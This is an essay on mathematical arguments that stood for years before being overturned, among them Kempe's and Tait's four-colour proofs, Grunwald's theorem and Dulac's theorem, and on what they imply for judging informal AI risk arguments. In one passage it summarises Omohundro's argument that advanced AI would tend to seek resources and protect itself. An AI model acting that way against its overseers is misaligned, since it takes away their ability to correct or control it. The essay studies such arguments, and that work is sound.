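# Long-unrefuted arguments later overturned, and what they imply for AI risk arguments

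## Deciding what counts as an overturned argument

An overturned argument is one that competent readers once accepted and that experts now agree does not work. Science and philosophy have examples, but the best-documented ones are in mathematics, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step is valid once someone points it out. Some overturned arguments stood for a few years and others for most of a century, while specialists taught them, cited them and built on them.

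These cases help us judge how much it counts in an argument's favor that able people have failed to refute it for ten or twenty years. It surely counts for something, since a careless mistake would probably have been found by then, but many bad arguments also went unrefuted for that long. How much it counts depends on how often accepted arguments fail and how long the failures take to be discovered, and we can't measure either without a rule for what counts as failing. The question matters most for arguments that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, and these largely include the older arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to cause great harm.

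### Arguments, flaws and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. For example, in the argument "Shops in this town shut on Sundays; today is Sunday; so the bakery is shut", the conclusion is "the bakery is shut".

Suppose someone argues that the bakery is closed because today is Sunday and all shops in this town close on Sundays. A flaw is a false premise or an invalid step that the argument needs. This argument has a flaw if today is Saturday. A gap is a missing step, which somebody may or may not be able to supply. Here the missing step is that the bakery is in this town. A map will probably confirm that it is, but if the bakery lies just over the boundary, the gap can't be filled. A counterexample is a case that breaks a general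 claim, such as a butcher in the town who serves customers every Sunday. An argument with any of these problems can still have a true conclusion, since the bakery may be closed because the baker is on holiday.

Gaps cause most of the trouble in practice, because nearly every published proof has some. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein 2022) uses the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between three kinds of gap. Often an author has worked through a step and left it out to spare the reader. Sometimes the author never checked the step, and some accepted proofs contain steps that no mathematician has checked. Interviews with mathematicians suggest that these unchecked steps are mostly harmless. The third kind, which Fallis calls an inferential gap, is always a mistake, because the result does not follow in the way the author had in mind. Only an inferential gap is a flaw in the sense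 used above.

All of these look alike to a reader, though, who sees only that a step is missing. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) notes that a proof may count as refuted when neither reader nor author can fill a gap, and that a large gap can make a good proof look refuted. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a usable test in a set of instructions for people checking proofs. A gap is critical when the rest of the proof depends on the missing step and a competent reader cannot supply it by standard methods. This covers an induction with no base case or an appeal to a symmetry that does not hold, but not typos or skipped routine algebra.

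An argument's reputation for being flawed needs checking as much as a reputation for being sound, because readers can wrongly dismiss a proof even when they have a good test. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution to an old problem about number systems, and others presumed that it had inherited a gap from earlier work known to contain errors. Other mathematicians later proved the result independently. One of them, Harold Stark, then reexamined Heegner's paper and, according to Aberdein, reported in 1969 that the proof could easily avoid relying on the suspect work and that its real gap was very minor.

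The definitions fit proofs more closely than they fit arguments in ordinary language. A proof is deductive, so if its premises are true and its steps are valid, its conclusion cannot be false. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* points out that critics may show only that a proof fails to support its theorem, or they may also show that the theorem is false, but a false theorem cannot have a good proof. A counterexample to the theorem therefore guarantees that the proof has a flaw, even if nobody can find it.

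Most everyday and scientific arguments give weaker support than a valid deduction does. "The bakery has been shut every Sunday for ten years, so it will be shut this Sunday" is a good argument, but its conclusion may turn out false. New information can also weaken it, which cannot happen to a valid deduction; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this difference as basic. An informal argument can therefore lose its force without anyone having missed a mistake, and a failed prediction does not by itself show that the reasoning behind it was bad.

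### Publication, detection and acceptance

People who tell these stories tend to conflate three events: an author publishes the flawed argument, somebody points out in public that it fails, and the relevant experts accept that it does. Survival time is the number of years from publication to the first public identification of the flaw, and recognition lag is the further time until the experts agree.

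To count as overturned, an argument must also have been accepted. *Enquête sur les modes d'existence des êtres mathématiques (version augmentée)* (2018) coins the term *erreur post demonstratio*, an error after the demonstration, and distinguishes it from the blunders of a student who cannot yet construct a proof. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) gives as an example of a gap, does not count either, because the problem surfaced by September 1993, soon after Wiles announced the proof that June and well before publication.

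The three events can be far apart, as they were for a paper that Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published in 1991. They claimed to prove a version of the homotopy hypothesis, which says roughly that a certain kind of algebraic structure can encode every shape, if one ignores stretching and bending. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson argued in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that this version could not be true. He showed that the structures fail to capture even a simplified description of an ordinary sphere, but he could not say where the 1991 proof went wrong.

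Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and had persuaded each other that it did not apply. In the lecture slides *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Voevodsky admitted that he had still believed the result until the autumn of 2013. According to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), the field had largely sided with Simpson by 2017, although the location of the mistake was still unclear. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traced the mistake to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4 and gave a counterexample to that sentence. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) treats it as settled that the proof was incorrect and the result false.

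| Event | Year | Years since publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kapranov and Voevodsky publish | 1991 | 0 |
| Simpson publishes a counterexample | 1998 | 7 |
| Voevodsky stops believing the result | 2013 | 22 |
| A paper describes the field as largely agreed | 2017 | 26 |
| A paper identifies the faulty sentence | 2020 | 29 |

The argument survived seven years if a counterexample is enough to overturn it, and about 29 if someone must identify the faulty step. Seven is the better figure, because any proof of a false theorem must contain an error. The recognition lag is harder to measure. Voevodsky says that other researchers stopped using the result after Simpson's paper appeared, so doubt spread early, but he did not accept that the result was wrong for fifteen years. A field accepts a refutation gradually and mostly without a record, so choosing any single year is partly arbitrary.

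The word "public" in the definition also matters, because specialists can know of a problem for years before outsiders can learn of it. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician in Kyoto, posted some 500 pages claiming to prove the *abc* conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* where *a* + *b* = *c*. Peter Scholze questioned one step, Corollary 3.12, in a blog comment in December 2017. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, replied that three people had independently written to him about the same step after he reported on a December 2015 workshop.

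Mochizuki's proof does not yet count as an overturned argument. Scholze and Jakob Stix spent most of a week in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that no small change would rescue it. Mochizuki replied that they had refuted a simplified theory of their own making. In 2021 his papers appeared, with the disputed proof broadly unchanged, in a journal where he is editor-in-chief, though the board had excluded him from handling them. Aberdein suggests that the case may be a "deep disagreement", in which the two sides share too little for any common principle to decide between them. Mochizuki's replies did not persuade most mathematicians, but if experts still dispute whether the proof has a flaw, there is no agreed date on which the flaw was identified.

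### What becomes of the conclusion

Once experts accept a flaw, the conclusion can go one of four ways.

- **The argument is repairable.** Around 2000 Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma in a paper he had written in 1992–93 was wrong as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected version in 2006.
- **Somebody proves the conclusion another way.** Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before a critic broke it, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer in 1976.
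- **The conclusion is false.** This was the fate of the Kapranov–Voevodsky result.
- **The matter stays open.** Mark Spivakovsky announced a proof of a conjecture about resolution of singularities, a way of smoothing out the sharp points of geometric objects. Mathematicians believed it for several years until a mistake turned up, and Voevodsky still listed the conjecture as open in 2014.

The line between repairing a proof and writing a new one is blurry. A single paragraph in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch had to be replaced with 30 pages of complicated reasoning, which could fairly be called either. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on the reliability of mathematics, uses a coarser division between cases where only the proof was wrong and cases where the theorem was false too. That division captures the difference that matters most to someone who relied on the result, but it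 leaves out conclusions that have lost their support without being shown false. Counting those as false would overstate the damage done by flawed arguments, and counting them as true would understate it.

A conjecture, unlike a flawed argument, is a claim that people believe, or at least work on, without a proof. Refuting it overturns a belief but need not invalidate any proof. In the 1970s and 1980s, topologists found certain exotic shapes in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Many felt confident that the pattern would continue, and they built a large body of further conjectures on it. Michael Hopkins, Michael Hill and Douglas Ravenel then proved that no such shapes exist in dimension 254 or above. Nobody had claimed to deduce that the pattern would continue, so their proof exposed no invalid deduction. The researchers did have a weaker argument, which generalized from five cases to all the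 rest, so outside mathematics it can be hard to separate a conjecture from an informal argument for it.

### Informal AI risk arguments and their comparison group

An informal AI risk argument is an argument in ordinary language that advanced AI is likely to cause great harm, based on concepts that nobody has fully defined. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, even if their goals were very different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that building a machine far more capable than people could lead to catastrophe by default. Proof has rarely settled such arguments because it needs exact definitions, and words like "goal" and "intelligence" have several competing ones. Experiment has rarely settled them because the systems they describe did not exist when the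 arguments were made. A test on an existing system can support or weaken one premise, but the conclusion concerns more capable systems, and nobody can responsibly cause a catastrophe to test it. Programmers find many errors by running software on random inputs. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* raises the question of how to do the same to a theory of existential risk but does not answer it.

When an argument can't be tested directly, we can still look at how similar arguments have fared. A base rate is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases, and the reference class is the group chosen. Suppose a bakery opened on five of the last fifty Sundays, and three of those five were among the four Sundays in December. The base rate is one in ten for all Sundays and three in four for Sundays in December. Both figures are correct, and a customer can't choose between them by arithmetic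 alone.

Possible comparisons for an AI risk argument include published proofs, philosophical arguments, long-range predictions about technology and earlier warnings of disaster. Proofs have the clearest record but are probably the least similar to AI risk arguments, because their terms are exactly defined and a critic can check them line by line. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who suspects that mathematicians' intuition for what is true works only in their own field and sees no equivalent in risk assessment. If he is right, a finding that theorems usually remain true even when their proofs are faulty would offer little reassurance about an AI argument.

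A collection of famous failures does not supply a base rate. Calculating one also requires the number of accepted arguments that held up under equally close scrutiny, which hardly anyone records. Arguments with flaws that nobody has noticed would also be wrongly counted as having held up.

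## Following one failure step by step in Kempe's four-colour proof

Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem from 1879 until 1890, although its mistake lies in a single sentence. The proof is short enough to follow in full, and anyone with four coloured pencils can reproduce the mistake.

*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties different. He asked whether the same was true of every map. Arthur Cayley revived the question in 1878 and stated it precisely in a short note, *On the Colouring of Maps*. Two regions count as neighbours if they touch along a line but not if they touch only at a point, so opposite slices of a pie may have the same colour. Cayley also showed that a proof need only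 cover maps in which exactly three regions meet at every corner.

### Removing a region and putting it back

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer regions. Kempe's plan was to remove one region, X, colour the rest with four colours, then put X back and give it one of the four. If he could always do this, the map would not need five colours, so no such map could exist. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes Kempe's instructions for removing X, which were to cut a piece of paper to its shape, fasten it over the region, and extend the surrounding borders until they meet at a point on the patch.

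Kempe chose an X with at most five neighbours, and he proved that every map has such a region. His starting point was Euler's formula:

regions + corners = borders + 2

Three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends, so there are two-thirds as many corners as borders. Each border separates two regions, so if every region had six or more borders, there would be at most one-third as many regions as borders. Regions and corners together would then number no more than the borders, but Euler's formula requires exactly two more than the borders. At least one region must therefore have five or fewer borders.

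If X has three neighbours or fewer, at least one colour is free for it. The difficulty starts when X has four neighbours in four different colours. Kempe dealt with this using what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. A red–green chain consists of a red region, every green region that touches it, every red region that touches those, and so on until no more can be added. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two neighbouring regions the same colour, because every region bordering the chain from outside is blue or yellow.

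Kempe's proof is correct when X has four neighbours. Let these be A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow), in order around X. If A and C belong to different red–green chains, swapping the colours in A's chain turns A green and leaves C green, so X can be red. If A and C belong to the same red–green chain, that chain and X form a ring that separates B from D. No blue–yellow chain can cross the ring, so swapping the colours in B's blue–yellow chain turns B yellow without affecting D, and X can be blue.

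### Two swaps at once

With five neighbours and four colours, some colour must appear twice. Let the neighbours, again in order, be A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). If A and C belong to different red–yellow chains, swapping the colours in A's chain makes red available for X. The same works if A and D belong to different red–green chains.

That leaves maps in which a red–yellow chain joins A to C and a red–green chain joins A to D. Kempe correctly observed that the red–yellow chain separates B from D and E, so B's blue–green chain contains neither D nor E. He also correctly observed that the red–green chain separates E from B and C, so E's blue–yellow chain contains neither B nor C. He then swapped the colours in B's blue–green chain and in E's blue–yellow chain. This should turn B green and E yellow while A, C and D keep their colours, which would free blue for X.

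Either swap is safe by itself, but Kempe had checked both against the original colouring. Swapping B's blue–green chain can break the red–green chain that separated E from C, by turning some of its green regions blue. E's blue–yellow chain can then run through the break and reach C. If it does, swapping it turns C blue, so X still has a blue neighbour.

### A map with nine regions

Kempe's method can fail on a map with nine regions. Mathematicians usually draw such a map as a graph, with a dot for each region and a line between any two that touch. This one is called the Fritsch graph, after Rudolf and Gerda Fritsch. One region, X, touches five others, A, B, C, D and E. The remaining three, F, G and H, lie further out.

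| Region | Touches | Starting colour | After swapping B's blue–green chain | After then swapping E's blue–yellow chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, B, E, F, G | red | red | red |
| B | X, A, C, F | blue | green | green |
| C | X, B, D, F, H | yellow | yellow | blue |
| D | X, C, E, G, H | green | green | green |
| E | X, A, D, G | blue | blue | yellow |
| F | A, B, C, G, H | green | blue | yellow |
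| G | A, D, E, F, H | yellow | yellow | blue |
| H | C, D, F, G | red | red | red |

The starting colours meet all of Kempe's conditions. A red–yellow chain runs from A through G and H to C, and a red–green chain runs from A through F and H to D. B's blue–green chain consists of B and F, and E's blue–yellow chain consists of E and G.

Swapping the colours of B and F turns F from green to blue. This breaks the red–green chain from A to D, which ran through F. Because F touches both G and C, E's blue–yellow chain now runs from E through G and F to C. Swapping the colours along that chain turns E yellow, as Kempe wanted, but also turns C blue.

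Doing the swaps in the other order fails in the same way, except that D turns blue instead of C. Recolouring both original chains at the same time also fails, because F and G, which touch, both turn blue.

This map can still be coloured with four colours, with B, E and H blue, X and G red, A and C yellow, and D and F green. The example therefore refutes Kempe's method of getting from one colouring to another, but not the theorem.

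MathWorld's *Soifer Graph* describes another nine-region example, the Soifer graph, as the smallest possible map on which Kempe's method fails. It is the Fritsch graph with one line removed, according to MathWorld's *Fritsch Graph*.

### Heawood's map and Kempe's readers

Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published the first map of this kind in 1890. In his 25-region map, B's blue–green chain borders E's blue–yellow chain, so the double swap turns two touching regions blue. Heawood wrote that "either transposition prevents the other from being of any avail".

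Kempe, who had the most reason to resist the criticism, soon accepted it. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* recounts that he reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said that he could not correct it. But in 1896 the Belgian mathematician Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin pointed out the same error, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper.

The proof had capable readers. Kempe was a London barrister who had studied mathematics under Cayley, and *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem* (Crilly, 2005) reports that Cayley encouraged him to publish. James Joseph Sylvester commissioned the paper for his new *American Journal of Mathematics*. William Story read it before publication and simplified parts of it, then presented the proof at Johns Hopkins University in November 1879. Charles Peirce, a logician who had attempted a proof of his own in the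 1860s, attended that meeting and spoke about his work on the problem a month later. Kempe later published two improved versions.

It is harder to tell how many of these people checked the double swap. Dirac infers that the proof was generally accepted, partly because Cayley did not raise the problem again and partly because Heawood himself called it "the now apparently recognised proof". This is decent evidence that people believed the proof, but weak evidence that they checked it. We can't infer much from Kempe's honours either. He became a Fellow of the Royal Society and later its treasurer, but he was knighted only in 1912, long after the refutation.

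Explanations for why nobody tested the double swap are mostly guesswork. Sipka points to how Kempe wrote the paper. Its 16 diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, and none applies the argument to a complicated map. The rest is nearly all prose, which is difficult to check.

Trying a few examples might not have revealed the flaw. In *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009) turned the proof into a colouring procedure that always succeeds on maps with eight regions or fewer. Five groups programmed it separately and ran it on the Fritsch graph with the regions numbered in each of the 362,880 possible ways. The programs failed on 3.6% to 14.1% of these numberings, depending on details such as whether a program tried the two swaps in both orders. On Heawood's map, where the groups sampled numberings at random, the failure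 rate was 0.4% to 7.2%. People chose these maps because they cause trouble, so a Victorian reader who tried a handful of ordinary ones would probably have seen the method work every time.

Kempe's error was also harder to detect because the theorem is true. Nobody could find a map that needed five colours, so nothing outside the proof gave readers a reason to recheck it.

Hindsight can make Kempe's mistake look cruder than it was. Rutherford's slides, *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (2026), show his five-neighbour case with only one swap, which plainly leaves the other blue neighbour in place. The passage that Sipka quotes has both swaps, so to find the error a reader has to ask whether one swap affects the other.

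### Tait's proof

Kempe's 1880 version interested Peter Guthrie Tait, a professor at Edinburgh, who produced his own proof that year. Tait turned the problem into one about borders by showing that four colours are enough for the regions of a map exactly when three colours are enough for its borders, with all three colours meeting at every corner.

Colouring the borders would be easy if one could always trace a closed loop along them that visits every corner exactly once. The number of corners is always even, so one could alternate two colours along the loop and give every remaining border the third. Tait assumed that such a loop exists for any map formed by the faces of a convex flat-sided solid with three edges at each corner, and he stated this as a conjecture in 1884.

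Julius Petersen, a Danish mathematician, objected to Tait's proof in 1891. In 1898 he presented a graph of ten points, with three lines at each, whose lines cannot be coloured in Tait's way. *A renewal approach to prove the Four Color Theorem unplugged, Part I* (2023) describes this graph as a counterexample to Tait's proof, but its lines must cross when drawn on paper, so it does not come from a map. Petersen had shown that any successful argument would have to use the flatness of maps, but not that Tait's assumption was false for the maps Tait cared about.

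In 1946 William Tutte constructed a map with 25 regions, 69 borders and 46 corners that has no such loop, although four colours are enough for it too. *Some instructive mathematical errors* says Tait's proof stood for eleven years, as Kempe's did, which is fair if Petersen's objection in 1891 counts as identifying the flaw. Someone who thought Tait's assumption about the loop might still be proved could have waited 66 years to learn that it was false.

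### What survived

Heawood's 1890 paper also proved that five colours are enough for every map. Rutherford gives a version that uses Kempe's chains. If X has five neighbours in five different colours, we pick two that are not next to each other. If no chain joins them, a swap makes them the same colour. If a chain does join them, it separates two of the other neighbours, and one of those can safely change colour. The proof needs only one swap in either case, so there is no second swap that the first could spoil.

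Kempe's general strategy survived as well. He had listed four arrangements, a region with two, three, four or five neighbours, and shown that every map contains at least one of them. He then tried to show that each is reducible, meaning that any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, perhaps after swapping some colours. He failed only for the region with five neighbours. Later mathematicians kept the plan and replaced that region with larger clusters of regions.

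George Birkhoff showed in 1913 how this could work for a cluster of four five-sided regions. Six regions surround the cluster, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. Sixteen extend directly to the cluster, and Kempe's swaps convert the other fifteen into colourings that do. The work grows quickly with the size of the cluster, and Wilson gives 199,291 colourings for a ring of 14 regions. Heinrich Heesch, who developed a systematic way to find lists of clusters of which every map must contain at least one, thought in the 1940s that about ten thousand clusters might need checking. Wolfgang Haken, then a student, heard him lecture on this in 1948.

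Haken and Kenneth Appel announced a complete proof in June 1976, after about 1,200 hours of computer time. Rutherford puts their list at 1,936 clusters, while *Some instructive mathematical errors* gives 1,834. Appel and Haken later wrote that Kempe's argument contained "most of the basic ideas" of the correct proof. That description is generous but accurate about the method. However, anyone in 1890 who relied on it to judge how much work remained would have underestimated the task, since the one case Kempe got wrong took another 86 years to settle.

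The new proof also had mistakes, all of them repairable, and Appel and Haken published corrections in a 1989 book. Rutherford notes that the parts people had checked by hand contained more errors than the parts the computer had checked. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list to 633 clusters. In 2005 Georges Gonthier rewrote the entire proof so that a computer program could check every step.

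## Collecting other proofs that stood for years

The nine arguments in this table stood for between 7 and 58 years. Kempe's proof and Tait's each stood for 11 years, which is not especially long.

| Author and claim | Published | Flaw identified | Survival time | Fate of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Dehn, on discs in three-dimensional space | 1910 | 1929, by Hellmuth Kneser | 19 years | True; Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved it in 1957 |
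| Henri Dulac, on limit cycles | 1923 | 1981, by Yulij Ilyashenko | 58 years | Probably true, but without a proof that specialists have fully checked |
| Wilhelm Grunwald, on enlarging number systems | 1933 | 1948, by Shianghao Wang | 15 years | False as stated; Wang proved a corrected version in 1950 |
| Kurt Gödel, on a class of logical formulas with identity | 1933 | mid-1960s, by Stål Aanderaa | about 32 years | False; Warren Goldfarb published the refutation in 1984 |
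| Jan-Erik Roos, on limits in abstract algebra | 1961 | 2002, by Amnon Neeman | 41 years | False as stated |
| Noel Baker, on a class of complex functions | 1970 | 2018, by Julien Duval | 48 years | False |
| Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky, on the homotopy hypothesis | 1991 | 1998, by Carlos Simpson | 7 years | False |
| Yulij Ilyashenko, replacing Dulac's proof | 1991 | 2021, by Ilyashenko himself | 30 years | The same as for Dulac |
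| Phillip Rogaway, on the security of an encryption method | 2004 | 2018, by Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu | 14 years | False; they published practical attacks |

The rows for Roos, Baker and Rogaway come from *Proof errors*, a running list kept by the cryptographer Bernstein. Bernstein warns that the people he cites were not always the first to notice an error, so these three survival times may be too long.

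Dehn's case is the most benign because the lemma people relied on was true, though it had no valid proof for 47 years. It concerns a loop that forms the edge of a disc, where the disc may pass through itself away from the edge. Dehn claimed that the same loop is also the edge of a disc that never passes through itself. He tried to prove this by cutting the disc along the crossings and rejoining the pieces, but Kneser, who needed the lemma for his own work on surfaces, found that this doesn't always remove the crossings.

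### Grunwald's theorem and the number 16

Grunwald's theorem is about enlarging the rational numbers. If we add √2 and everything that arithmetic can make from it, some primes split into factors, such as 7 = (3 + √2)(3 − √2), while others, such as 5, stay prime. Grunwald, a student of the number theorist Helmut Hasse, claimed that we can choose how finitely many primes should behave and always find an enlargement that matches our choice and has a simple kind of symmetry called cyclic.

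Wang refuted this with the number 16. Let us call 16 an eighth power "at" a prime *p* if, for every power of *p*, we can find a whole number whose eighth power leaves the same remainder as 16 on division by it. To see where this holds, we factorise:

x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)

The first two brackets have a root at *p* if 2 or −2 has a square root there. The other two have roots if −1 has a square root, because 1 + √−1 is a root of the third bracket. At least one of these three square roots exists at every odd prime, because the product of two numbers without square roots at *p* always has one, so if 2 and −1 both lack square roots, their product −2 has one. So 16 is an eighth power at every odd prime. For example, 3⁸ − 16 = 6,545 = 5 × 7 × 11 × 17, so 3⁸ and 16 leave the same remainder when divided by any of those four primes. A standard method extends the match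 from *p* to *p*², *p*³ and so on.

The prime 2 is the exception. An eighth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 32, depending on whether the original number is even or odd, but 16 leaves a remainder of 16. The number 16 is also not the eighth power of any fraction, since its only real eighth roots are √2 and −√2, which are irrational.

This refutes Grunwald's theorem, which guarantees that there is a cyclic enlargement of degree eight in which 2 stays prime. Such an enlargement would assign to 16 a factor at each prime and one for the real numbers, and a central law of the subject requires these factors to multiply to 1. The factor is 1 wherever 16 is an eighth power, which includes every odd prime and the real numbers. At the prime 2 the factor would be −1, because 16 is 2⁴ and four steps are halfway round a cycle of eight. Their product would then be −1, so the enlargement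 cannot exist.

The theorem fails only for degrees divisible by eight, and over the rational numbers only if 2 is among the chosen primes, so testing it on degrees two to seven would have revealed no error. George Whaples published a second proof in 1942, using a different method. John Tate, then a student at Princeton, later recalled that a fellow student had presented one of the proofs in Emil Artin's seminar and nobody noticed anything wrong. Soon afterwards Wang came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma in the proof, and within an hour or two he had a counterexample to the theorem itself.

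Number theorists accepted Wang's counterexample almost immediately, because any of them could check it in minutes. His corrected theorem of 1950 states exactly when the exceptions occur.

### Gödel's closing remark

Gödel published no proof of his claim. His 1933 paper gave a mechanical procedure for deciding whether formulas of a certain form can be true in some possible arrangement of objects. The form is "for all x and y there exist ...", possibly after some opening "there exist" clauses. An example is "for any two towns there is a town with roads to both". In the last sentence of the paper, he claimed that the same method works if the formulas may also contain an identity sign, which lets them express "any two *different* towns".

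Adding identity changes what a formula can express. Without identity, we can replace every town with several indistinguishable copies, and no formula's truth will change. This helps greatly in building a finite example that satisfies a formula. With identity, a formula can require any two capitals to be the same town, which allows only one capital and so prevents us from copying it. That requirement takes exactly the two "for all" clauses that Gödel's class permits.

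In the mid-1960s, Aanderaa noticed that Gödel's proof does not carry over to formulas with identity. This removed the support for the claim but did not show it was false, and logicians spent nearly two more decades on the question. Goldfarb then proved that no decision procedure can exist, even for formulas that begin with "for all x and y there exists z" and have no other quantifiers. His paper appeared in 1984, six years after Gödel's death and 51 years after the claim.

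Gödel said his method would work for the extended class but gave no argument that readers could check. In effect, they treated the missing proof as a harmless gap. They would probably have wanted at least a sketch from most other authors. But Gödel had proved the incompleteness theorems two years earlier and rarely made mistakes in print, so their trust was reasonable, even though it turned out to be misplaced.

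### The counterexample that Voevodsky did not believe

By contrast, a refutation of Kapranov and Voevodsky's result was in print for fifteen years while one of them went on believing the theorem. Simpson's objection starts from the way two-dimensional pieces combine in their algebraic structures, either side by side or one above the other. If the rules for combining them hold exactly, we can slide two pieces around each other through blank spaces, so their order makes no difference.

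On an actual sphere, the order does have an effect. The pieces correspond to ways of wrapping a sheet around the sphere. Two of these can also change places, but the exchange is a movement that introduces a twist no further movement can remove. A structure in which the exchange makes no difference cannot represent this twist, so it cannot describe the sphere correctly.

Specialists already knew this argument for structures in which every operation has an exact inverse. Kapranov and Voevodsky required inverses only up to a higher-dimensional correction, so it was understandable to think that the argument did not apply to their structures. Simpson showed that it still applies under this weaker requirement.

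In his 2014 lecture, Voevodsky gave two reasons why his mistake went uncorrected for so long. Simpson had not located the faulty step, so others could not easily tell whether the error was in the proof or in the counterexample. Kapranov and Voevodsky also had strong reputations by 1998, and nobody came forward to challenge them. The first reason is understandable but logically weak, because one of the two papers had to be wrong and Simpson's was easier to check. It dealt with a single sphere, while the theorem covered every shape.

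### Dulac's theorem and its replacements

Mathematicians have now accepted and later rejected two proofs of Dulac's theorem. Dulac claimed that a flow on a plane has only finitely many limit cycles if polynomials determine its direction and speed at each point. A limit cycle is a closed path in the flow with no other closed paths nearby.

In *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"*, Yeung (2024) explains Dulac's strategy. If there were infinitely many limit cycles, they would have to crowd towards a point where the current stops, towards a closed path, or towards a polycycle, which is a ring of such stopping points joined by paths. Polycycles are the hard case. Suppose we start at a small distance x from the ring, follow the current once around, and return at distance Δ(x). Our path is closed if Δ(x) = x. Dulac found a series that approximates Δ(x) more and more closely as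 x shrinks. If the series differs from x, its largest extra term should keep Δ(x) on one side of x near the ring, so no path there closes. Dulac concluded that if the series is simply x, then Δ(x) equals x exactly. Every path near the ring would then be closed, so none would be a limit cycle.

However, two different functions can have the same approximating series. The function x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x) has the same series as x, because e^(−1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x as x approaches zero. At x = 0.01, e^(−1/x) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The function still equals x infinitely many times near zero, and a flow with this return map would have infinitely many limit cycles. Dulac needed to prove that return maps never behave like this, but he assumed it.

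According to *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018), Ilyashenko discovered the gap in 1981 while lecturing on Dulac's problem. He published his analysis in *Dulac's memoir "On limit cycles" and related problems* (1985). Yeung credits him with a counterexample to Dulac's inference and a valid proof, unquestioned since, for polycycles whose stopping points are all of the simplest type.

Ilyashenko published a full proof in 1991, and the French mathematician Jean Écalle published another at about the same time. Both were far longer than Dulac's. The matter still seemed closed in 2018, when *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* described Dulac as right in principle and merely incomplete. Ilyashenko had begun a two-part digest of his "revised proof" in *Finiteness theorems for limit cycles* (2016).

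At a conference in 2021, Ilyashenko announced that his proof had a flaw. A change of coordinates he relied on does not generally map real numbers to real numbers, so his series can have complex values even though the distances they describe are real. Taking only the real part spoils the property that makes the series determine the function.

Yeung had begun studying the proof in 2020 to make it more accessible. He found a second problem, which he traced to a claim on page 198 of Ilyashenko's 1991 book. The proof uses this claim to show that a series that differs from x must have a largest extra term. Without such a term, the series itself could oscillate, and Δ(x) could cross x over and over. Yeung gave an explicit counterexample to the claim, though not to the theorem. He also showed that the proof still works for one restricted family of polycycles that Ilyashenko's earlier result does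 not cover.

Specialists seem to have accepted that the gap exists. In mid-2024, *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* still called it a "possible gap", though the note avoided relying on the finiteness results. Yeung's work appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Dulac's Theorem Revisited*. *Some new criteria for the uniqueness of limit cycles in Rayleigh-Liénard systems* (Chen, Xiao and Zhang, 2026) states without qualification that Yeung identified a gap.

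That leaves Écalle's proof as the main support for the general theorem. People have counted it as finished since the early 1990s, and nobody has reported an error in it. But Yeung writes that mathematicians have not digested it after three decades, and he finds it hard to believe that nobody could have drawn a detailed proof from it in that time. He conjectures that it can be worked out in full without further difficulties.

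In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. One of them, 160 pages long, claims that a single limit holds for all flows of a given degree, which would imply Dulac's theorem. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey based largely on AI readings of selected manuscripts, reports that this manuscript also claims to repair the gap Yeung found. The manuscript has not been peer reviewed, and no computer has checked its main result. Xie recommends a detailed examination of three sections, 80 pages in total, that verify that the method applies. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Chen and colleagues call for careful independent verification, which is surely right, since two accepted proofs on this problem have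 already turned out to have gaps.

### Why readers missed the flaws

Dehn's flaw, and probably Dulac's, lasted partly because the theorem was true and so had no counterexamples to find, as with Kempe's. For the false theorems, the counterexamples were in places where few people had a reason to look, such as degree eight for Grunwald.

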